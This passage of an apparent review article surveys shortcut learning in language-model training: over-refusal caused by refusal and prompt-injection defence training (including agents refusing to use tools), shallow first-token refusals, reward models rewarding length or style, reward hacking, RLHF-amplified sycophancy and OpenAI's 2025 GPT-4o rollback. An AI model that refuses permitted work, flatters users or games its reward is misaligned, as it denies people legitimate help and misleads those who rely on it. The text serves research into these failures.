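Paraphrasing alone made almost no difference, so the models had learned something broader than exact words. Refusals became less common as the requests lost more of their original content, although in Llama 2 part of this difference existed before training. Xue and colleagues also trained the Llama 3 model on refusals alone (*α* = 1). It then refused at least 96% of requests at every level, but this is weak evidence about triggers because the training contained no helpful answers.

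The researchers then measured how similar Llama 2's internal activity was for different requests. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and averaged it from the 15th layer onward. For each harmless request in a test set called Koala, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers. The requests that the model refused were more similar to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered.

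To fix this, they added the missing contrast to the training data. They paired 248 triggers with helpful answers and used these pairs in place of about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public collection. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

| Test | Before refusal training | With ordinary examples | With answered triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
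| School arithmetic refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The answered triggers prevented many mistaken refusals but slightly reduced safety. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level, but this happened in only 2 of 20 comparisons across all their models and training methods. The model trained with ordinary examples was also an unusually poor baseline because it refused nearly every arithmetic problem. Lu and colleagues trained a different version of Llama 3 on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and it still answered 59% of the OR-Bench prompts.

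A further test supports the idea that the helpful examples must closely resemble the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the answered triggers with their level 2 versions, refusals of general questions rose from 21% to 55%, and with the level 3 versions they rose to 60%. All these figures come from searching for standard refusal phrases, which can miscount an apologetic but useful answer as a refusal.

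### Why refusals spread to similar requests

Lu and colleagues explain this spread through *learning dynamics*, the study of how training on one example changes a model's output on another. Suppose a model is learning to refuse a harmful request *x*. For any other request *x'*, a small training step has roughly this effect:

change in the probability of refusing *x'* ∝ *K(x', x)*

*K* measures how much the outputs for the two requests depend on the same weights in the same way. The researchers calculate it by multiplying the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the weights. They consider only the first token of the reply, because it largely determines whether the rest will be a refusal.

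Suppose a model starts with a 5% chance of refusing any request, which corresponds to log-odds of about -3. Training then adds 5 to the log-odds for harmful requests. If harmless look-alikes are 0.8 times as similar to the training examples as other harmful requests are, their log-odds rise by 4. The model now refuses 88% of harmful requests but also 73% of the look-alikes. Including examples of the model helping in the training data can counteract this, but only if they are similar enough to the look-alikes.

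Lu and colleagues measured *K* for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. A typical look-alike is a question about how to kill a process in Python. The similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes was high and fairly stable throughout training, so ordinary refusal training did little to separate them. In three models, refusals of harmful requests and look-alikes rose together. One model's probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% during training.

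The researchers added a stage called *contrastive refinement* before refusal training. It adjusts the earlier layers so that the model's internal representations of harmful requests become more similar to each other and less similar to those of harmless look-alikes. For this stage, the researchers used 500 harmful requests and 250 look-alikes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. The table compares this method with standard refusal training and with adding the XSTest look-alikes to the training data. Each cell gives the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts answered, then the share of harmful requests handled safely.

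| Model | Standard training | Look-alikes added | Contrastive refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 72% / 72% | 69% / 77% | 83% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34% / 95% | 53% / 95% | 71% / 94% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 59% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 85% / 91% |

The same look-alikes helped much more when the training explicitly contrasted them with harmful requests, and *K* between the two groups also fell, as the theory predicts. But Llama 3's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions dropped from 56% to 51%, so the extra stage seems to have damaged some of its knowledge.

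### Models trained to resist inserted instructions

Developers also fine-tune chatbots to resist prompt injection. Two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, teach a model to follow its user's instructions and ignore those an attacker has inserted into other text. In the training data for these defences, attacks often come late in the prompt, contain characteristic words and cover few topics. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether models had learned to rely on these features.

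To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted how often a model gave no usable answer to each. The table shows the results for MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Defence | No answer to first question | No answer to second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
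| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama results are hard to interpret because the second question was in a part of the prompt meant for data, where the defences are designed to stop models from following instructions. For Mistral, both questions were part of the same user instruction, so its results are better evidence that the defences trained it to neglect later text. The failure count includes any reply without a recognisable answer, so some of these failures may not be refusals.

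Li and colleagues also report that alarming words raised false refusals by up to 50 percentage points. That figure is for LakeraGuard, a separate detector, which flagged 9% of ordinary harmless prompts and 59% of harmless prompts with three alarming words each. But the two sets contained different prompts, and LakeraGuard still flagged 48% of the second set after the researchers removed the alarming words. Another detector, ProtectAIv2, depended more on the words, and removing them reduced its false alarms from 54% to 24%. The fine-tuned chatbots only had to say whether a prompt was an attack. On prompts with alarming words, their false alarm rates ranged from 3 points lower to 12 points higher than those of the undefended versions.

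The evidence for a bias against unfamiliar topics is weaker. The paper's abstract mentions accuracy drops of up to 40%, but average accuracy on three academic tests fell by 9 to 19 percentage points. The largest drop was from 31.6% to 12.8%, for Llama 3 with StruQ. Li and colleagues did not compare these tests with familiar topics, so the defences may have made the models worse in general.

Mistaken refusals can do more damage in an agent, which completes a task in steps by calling software tools and reading the results. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave 97 harmless tasks to agents based on Llama 3 and Mistral. They checked the first step separately because the agent had not yet read any outside text that could contain an attack. Undefended models produced a valid action at this step 97% to 98% of the time. With the SecAlign defense, the rate fell to 53% or 54%, mostly because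 the models refused to use their tools. With the StruQ defense, it fell to 23% or 24%, mostly because the models wrote malformed commands, which suggests a lost skill more than a tendency to refuse.

Mistral with SecAlign finished 1% of the tasks, compared with 51% without it, and ran out of steps on the rest. Llama 3 with StruQ finished 80%, compared with 87% without it, so agents can sometimes recover from a bad first step. The defended models also refused 25% to 71% of harmless technical texts that used security terms, while the undefended ones refused none.

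But Meta's official version of SecAlign, built on the newer Llama 3.1, produced a valid first action in 95% of tasks and finished 86%. So training against prompt injection doesn't have to cause this much damage, and the details of the training probably matter a lot.

### Refusals concentrated in the first few words

A chatbot's refusal often depends on how its reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2 and Gemma models with and without safety training. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama began 96% of its replies with one of two standard refusal phrases.

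The researchers then made the versions without safety training begin their replies with a short refusal. This reduced Llama's rate of harmful replies from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's from 85% to between 1% and 14%. In ordinary writing, people who begin by refusing rarely go on to comply, and the models had already learned this pattern. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by making such openings more likely.

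To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to each possible next token in a harmful reply. They used the *KL divergence*:

KL = Σ P(token | trained) · log [P(token | trained) / P(token | untrained)]

The divergence is zero when the versions agree. If safety training raises the chance of a refusal opening from 2% to 96%, and we group all other openings together, the divergence is 0.96 · log(0.96 / 0.02) + 0.04 · log(0.04 / 0.98), or about 3.6. In both model families, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

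The training data helps explain why. People who write example refusals don't usually start to help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one. Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models were much more likely to continue with harmful content once a reply had begun without a refusal.

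Later work has made refusals less shallow. The staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at positions 20 to 100 of a reply. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as its harmful reply gets longer, even though it keeps writing.

A shallow refusal can still follow from a correct judgment of harm, but the model makes that judgment before it writes an answer, so it can judge only the request. Making refusals deeper also does not prevent over-refusal. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ordinary helpful examples and on examples in which a refusal follows a short cooperative opening, a remedy proposed by Qi and colleagues. The model still refused almost all of the hard harmless prompts in OR-Bench.

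### Recognising harm without acting on it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* whether models that refuse harmful requests also recognise the harm. A chatbot's prompt usually has a few formatting tokens after the user's text. The researchers compared internal activity at the end of the user's text with activity at the end of the whole prompt, focusing particularly on the models' mistakes.

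When a model refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one, its internal activity at the end of the user's text still resembled its activity for other requests of the same kind. At the end of the whole prompt, its activity instead matched its decision to refuse or answer. So in many cases of over-refusal, the model seems to have represented the request as harmless and refused anyway.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues also identified a *harmfulness direction*, the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless requests. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction described earlier was only about 0.1. To see what each direction does, they asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, shifting the activity along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting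 it along the refusal direction left the answer at "No".

A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post objected that a model that was really refusing would decline to answer, not say "No". The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mainly promote words associated with refusal. That possibility makes the example with a harmless request ambiguous, because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical refusal word. Their example with a harmful request is more informative because the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a direction representing harm should do.

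Other studies also find at least a partial separation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) calls the two representations "partially distinct". Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, examined a Llama model on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Refusals of harmful requests shared one direction, while mistaken refusals differed from task to task. Weakening the shared direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of refusal apart from the first layer on, but Maskey and colleagues warn that it may just have detected differences in wording.

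These results make it harder to interpret the distances that Xue and colleagues measured between refused requests and triggers. They used the last token, and if that was the last token of the whole prompt, two requests might look similar there because the model is about to refuse both rather than because they share a cue.

This is also in some tension with Lu and colleagues, who found that harmful requests and look-alikes remain closely linked during training. *K* measures how a weight update on one request affects another, so two requests could have distinguishable representations and still influence each other strongly. But Lu and colleagues also report that internal features do not reliably separate the two groups in recent models, which is a more direct disagreement.

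If a model represents harm correctly, developers can use that representation directly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that reads this representation. With the Qwen2 model, it detected 75% of harmful requests phrased persuasively, while Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, detected 18%. *HARC* (2026) instead uses fine-tuning to link the harmfulness and refusal directions.

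*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates don't show whether a model fails to represent harm or represents it but fails to act on it. The first problem calls for more or better safety data, while the second calls for a better connection between recognising harm and refusing. Over-refusal is ambiguous in the same way, so a refusal alone is poor evidence that a model represents the request as harmful.

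### Tests of over-refusal

XSTest, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2023, was the first dedicated test of over-refusal. Its 250 hand-written safe prompts in ten categories resemble unsafe ones on the surface. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of 1,319. A language model wrote the prompts and several others checked them. OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

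*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on requests about protein design. Each of its 47 sets of three prompts posed the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a protein that was a toxin or came from a tightly regulated organism. The models' refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

To measure how well a model distinguished the lowest-risk prompts from the highest-risk ones, the researchers used *Youden's J*:

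*J* = share of highest-risk prompts refused - share of lowest-risk prompts refused

A model that refuses everything or nothing has a *J* of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.79, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting high-risk prompts.

A high *J* doesn't prove that a model judges harm. The published example of a high-risk prompt describes its protein as a toxin, so a model could score well by recognising such words. The high-risk prompts also describe legitimate research, so refusing them is not always right. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same standard reason, which Weidener and colleagues attribute to filtering outside the models rather than to the models' own reasoning.

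Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models show a similar difference between the models and the filters around them. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and it reports very low rates for Fable 5 on requests about the company's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses more harmless ones.

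*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5, with its classifiers in place, refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long agent projects, and nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch, but still block some.

### Can reasoning about a written policy help?

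One proposed remedy is to have the model reason about a written safety policy before it answers. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a version of this, called *deliberative alignment*, in 2024. A policy can state distinctions that refusal examples leave implicit, such as the difference between translating a threatening letter and writing one. Reasoning also lets the model work through the whole request before it starts its reply, whose first words seem to largely determine whether it refuses. If the model already represents the request as harmless, its reasoning might use that representation.

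However, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so an alarming word could lead the model to cite the wrong rule at the start of its reasoning and then write a plausible justification for refusing. The examples used to teach the reasoning could contain the same coincidences as ordinary refusal data. If every example about locks concludes that the policy forbids help, the model may learn to associate locks with that conclusion.

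There is little direct evidence on whether deliberative alignment helps. Neither Li and colleagues nor Li and Zhao tested it, though both discuss it as related work. The earlier results for classifiers and judges suggest that reasoning alone is not enough to prevent learned shortcuts. Refusal phrases still misled the GuardReasoner classifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote helped one judge but made another easier to fool.

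A fair test would be to train the same model on the same requests with and without policy reasoning, then compare how often each version refuses harmful requests and the matching refusal triggers. If reasoning reduces reliance on wording, the version trained with it should refuse the triggers less often but still refuse harmful requests at a high rate.

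## Reward models that score surface features, and policies that exploit them

Refusal training works mainly from example answers. For qualities that are hard to demonstrate, such as a helpful tone, developers usually rely on a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. They then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model, so if the reward model relies on a shortcut, the chatbot can learn to produce the features that the shortcut rewards.

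### How a surface feature enters the score

Most reward models use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns the scores of two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 73%. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers fit the reward model by minimising its average loss over all comparisons:

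loss = -log P(the answer the rater chose)

Suppose raters compare answers that differ only in whether they end with a friendly remark, and they choose the friendly one 62% of the time. The score difference that best fits these choices is log(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5, so the reward model learns to add about half a point for the remark. It may also learn to reward the remark even if the raters don't care about it. If one chatbot wrote most of the better answers and also tended to end with a friendly remark, the remark would help predict the raters' choices, and a reward model that measures quality imperfectly would score answers higher for including it.

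Policies usually learn to exploit such a preference during training, without an attacker. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute long-windedness and flattery to training that amplifies whatever surface features correlate with high scores, because these features are easier to produce than better answers.

People who supply ratings can also exploit a reward model. If honest raters are indifferent to a trait, they choose answers with it 50% of the time. Dishonest raters who always choose the answer with the trait can raise that to 62% by supplying 24% of the ratings in comparisons where only one answer has it. For a rare trait, this could be a small number of ratings.

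### How training amplifies a small preference

Developers usually penalise the policy for moving too far from a *reference policy*, the model as it was before this stage of training. Training then aims for the highest value of

average reward - *β* · KL divergence from the reference policy

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that achieves this. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*,

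P(*y* | *x*) = P_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*) / *Z*(*x*)

P_ref is the reference policy's probability, and *Z* is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore keeps the reference policy's answers but makes each one more or less likely depending on its score.

Take the friendly remark, worth 0.5 points, and a *β* of 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the remark by exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148. If the reference policy adds the remark to 1% of its answers, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 148 to 99, and the remark now appears in 60% of answers. The raters had only a mild preference for it, but the policy uses it 60 times as often as before. The outcome depends heavily on *β*:

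| *β* | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

This calculation assumes that the remark is independent of everything else the reward model scores. If answers with the remark always scored 0.3 points lower for other reasons, their net advantage would be 0.2 points and their share would rise only to about 7%. The starting share also matters, because a trait found in one answer in a million would still be very rare after its odds rose 148-fold. But a judge that accepts a near-empty answer gives it a full point, which at a *β* of 0.1 multiplies its odds against a rejected answer by about 22,000.

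Real training only approximates this ideal policy, and developers often stop early. A good reason to do so is *overoptimization*, which Wang and colleagues describe as a pattern in which the reward keeps rising during long training while the actual quality of the answers levels off and then falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

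Developers cannot avoid the problem just by removing the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but it aims for the same ideal policy as training with a reward model. According to Wang and colleagues, models trained with DPO also learn to write longer answers and get worse with too much training.

### Length, the best-known example

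The clearest early evidence concerned answer length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and synthetic preferences about conversations (RLCD). The models wrote longer answers after training on all three.

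Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards within each group to measure how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They also trained policies with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. AI judges then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's, where a 50% win rate would mean the judges favored neither.

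| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
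| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In WebGPT, raters chose longer answers only slightly more often, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learned. The models never became confident on most training comparisons. In most of the comparisons where they did, the longer answer had won, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually favoured the longer answer.

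The AI judges may favour long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result for the length-only reward. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as long as those from the policy trained on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but these won only 48% of the time. Training towards a target length while staying close to the starting model evidently improved the answers in ways other than length. The learned reward, which was supposed to represent human judgment, added little to that improvement.

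These models are now old, and length is the shortcut that developers know best, but recent reward models still struggle to adjust to what a prompt asks for. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote four answers to each of 1,097 questions, varying stylistic features such as formality, technical detail and length. For each answer, they wrote a prompt that called for that style. For a question about armed robbery, for example, one prompt could ask for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

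The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer out of four 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Several models trained with DPO were only slightly better than chance. Accuracy alone does not show whether these failures come from a fixed preference for one style or from a general inability to tell the styles apart. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people checked only a fifth of them, so some of the "right" answers may be debatable.

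### What reward models memorise

A reward model can predict a rater's choice by applying a general rule or by memorising that particular comparison. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. For every comparison they calculated

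memorization = P(chosen answer | trained on the comparison) - P(chosen answer | not trained on it)

averaged over the relevant models. If the average is 0.95 with the comparison in the training data and 0.90 without it, memorization is 0.05, and a general rule was enough. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.30, memorization is 0.60. The model's general rules pointed to the wrong answer, and it got the comparison right only by memorising it.

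Verhoeven and colleagues used two public datasets in which people rated answers in their own conversations. PRISM has 57,900 comparisons from about 1,400 people, with answers from 21 chatbots. Community has 137,000 comparisons from about 770 people, with answers from a single chatbot. The researchers described each answer by 84 features, such as its complexity, its politeness and whether it complied with the request, and added information about the users and chatbots. They trained a small network to predict memorization from these features and estimated how much each one contributed.

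In PRISM, the most important feature was which chatbot had written the answer. Nobody gave the reward model this information, so it must have identified the chatbots by their styles. It strongly favoured some chatbots, mostly ones that people also preferred. When a person chose an answer from an unpopular chatbot, the reward model often got the comparison wrong unless that comparison was in its training data. Writing style is easy to imitate, so a policy trained with such a reward model could raise its score by sounding like a popular chatbot without becoming as good.

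In Community, where all the answers came from one chatbot, the reward model did much worse on unseen comparisons from raters with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these raters had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed, and concluded that the model had memorised an artefact of how the data was collected. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the data cannot show which one matters.

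In both datasets, as expected, the reward model easily predicted comparisons in which the longer or more complex answer won, and had to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, some of the comparisons that depended most on memorisation had very short winning answers, sometimes a single word.

The model also readily learned that people prefer answers that do what they ask, but had to memorise cases in which they preferred a refusal. A reward model like this could work against refusal training, because it would tend to favour compliant answers on new prompts.

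In PRISM, memorization also improved the reward models most on comparisons where the person had rated one answer far above the other, although it would be more useful for subtle or controversial cases that no simple rule covers. Increasing an already large difference between the model's scores for two answers still lowers the Bradley-Terry loss a little, which may explain this pattern.

These findings are associations and don't prove what causes the scores. The features explained only 33% to 39% of the variation in memorization, and the estimates are noisy because the study held out each comparison only five times. A smaller experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions.

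### Preferences that predate the preference data

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model pretrained on huge amounts of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether preferences from pretraining survive in the reward model. They gave ten leading open reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

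Psychologists study values using groups of words such as *agency* words ("success", "skills"), which concern individual achievement, and *communion* words ("love", "friends"), which concern relationships. Across 27 positive prompts, reward models built from Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built from Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 negative prompts about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and about four communion words and two agency words for the Llama-based models.

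Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, yet the top answer was a version of "Love" for the Gemma-based model and "Freedom" for the Llama-based one. Different preference data therefore did not cause this difference. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models, before reward-model training.

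They also used the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. If training against a reward turns one model into another, the reward must equal, up to a constant for each prompt,

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* · log [P₂(*y* | *x*) / P₁(*y* | *x*)]

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities before and after training. This makes it possible to treat the difference between any two language models as a reward. The researchers gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use, since the raw formula exaggerates differences between words that neither would ever say. Going from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, the word with the highest reward was "Freedom", and "Love" was second from the bottom, above only a formatting symbol. In all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

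Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data could remove the difference between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models by training their own with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. It mostly disappeared with roughly 100,000 or more comparisons from another dataset, though models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Another developer's pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve abilities of the original model.

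A preference for freedom over love is not a mistake, and one-word answers are very different from normal conversation. But the finding matters because checking every comparison in the preference data would not reveal the preference. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference policy might not help either, because if the policy and the reward model come from the same original model, both may start with the same bias.

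### When training makes flattery more common

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when the belief is wrong. Earlier studies found that it often increases with preference training. Training a policy against a reward model is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this training should increase sycophancy.

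Suppose a user's prompt contains a false belief, and the reference policy agrees with it in a share *p* of its answers and corrects it in the rest. For the ideal policy described earlier,

change in *p* = *p*(1 - *p*) · (*m*₁ - *m*₀) / *Z*

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(*r* / *β*) over agreeing answers, *m*₀ is the same average over corrections, and *Z* is the average over all answers. Sycophancy increases if *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. It barely changes if the model already corrects the user almost every time, because *p*(1 - *p*) is then close to zero.

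When the penalty is strong, the condition is simpler, and sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the rest. Suppose a model agrees half the time, every agreeing answer scores 1, and corrections score 0 except for one in ten, which score 3. The average reward is 1 for agreement and 0.3 for correction. With a stronger penalty (*β* = 2), the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 55%. With a weaker one (*β* = 0.5), it falls to 15%, because the policy now mostly produces the high-scoring corrections. If the rare high scores belonged to flattering answers instead, weakening the penalty could make a model sycophantic even when corrections had the higher average reward.

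Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward for agreement back to how raters chose between agreeing answers and corrections. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive.

This differs from asking which kind of answer wins more often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the flattery is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are +0.41 in the ordinary cases and -4.60 in the absurd ones, which average to about -0.09, so the reward slightly favours corrections. An auditor who counted wins could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a dataset.

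To test the theory, the researchers took factual questions from public tests and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They next had an ordinary chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as predicted. This is partly expected, since choosing the highest-scoring answers should favour whichever kind scores higher. But the researchers had measured the scores on another model's answers, so the test shows that a developer could predict the direction of the change without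 running the training. They did not test whether the theory predicts the size of the change.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that sycophancy should be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. This applies to any chatbot that learns from its users' ratings. It also applies to the PRISM and Community datasets, although Verhoeven and colleagues found that their measures of sycophancy explained little about the reward model's accuracy on either one.

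### The 2025 sycophancy rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and blames the problem on the company's focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

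OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals the company uses to train its models. This change and others had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it. Like the new reward signal, the user trial depended on how much users liked the answers, so a model trained to win their approval would tend to do well in it whether or not its answers were good for them.

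OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The explanation does fit the theory, because adding a signal that favours agreement, or weakening one that favours correction, raises the relative reward for agreeing. Training can then turn a small shift in reward into a large change in behaviour.

### The goblins of 2026

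OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a surface feature spread from a reward into a family of models. ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at first, but the habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated.

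ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", was meant to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. OpenAI did not publish the size of the advantage, but a small one could have been enough. With a *β* of 0.1, for example, a lead of 0.1 points would make a rare word about 2.7 times as common, close to the 2.75-fold increase after GPT-5.1.

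During training, creature words also became more common without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as with them. The formula for the ideal policy does not explain this, because it treats each prompt separately, and a reward given only to the Nerdy personality should then have affected only that personality. The same weights produce every personality, and what a model learns in one setting can carry over to others.

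OpenAI had used some of the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples, which could reinforce the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as similar verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more often than GPT-5.4.

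OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the words, and filtered the words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins. Users had noticed the words because they were odd. A more ordinary phrase favoured by a reward could have spread in the same way without anyone asking where it came from.

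## Finding shortcuts by checking the training data and running controlled tests

Developers can look for shortcuts less obvious than ChatGPT's goblins before users or attackers find them. They can start by counting patterns in the training data, which takes minutes and doesn't require a model. They then have to test the model itself, because a pattern in the data only makes a shortcut possible.

### Counting which words go with which labels

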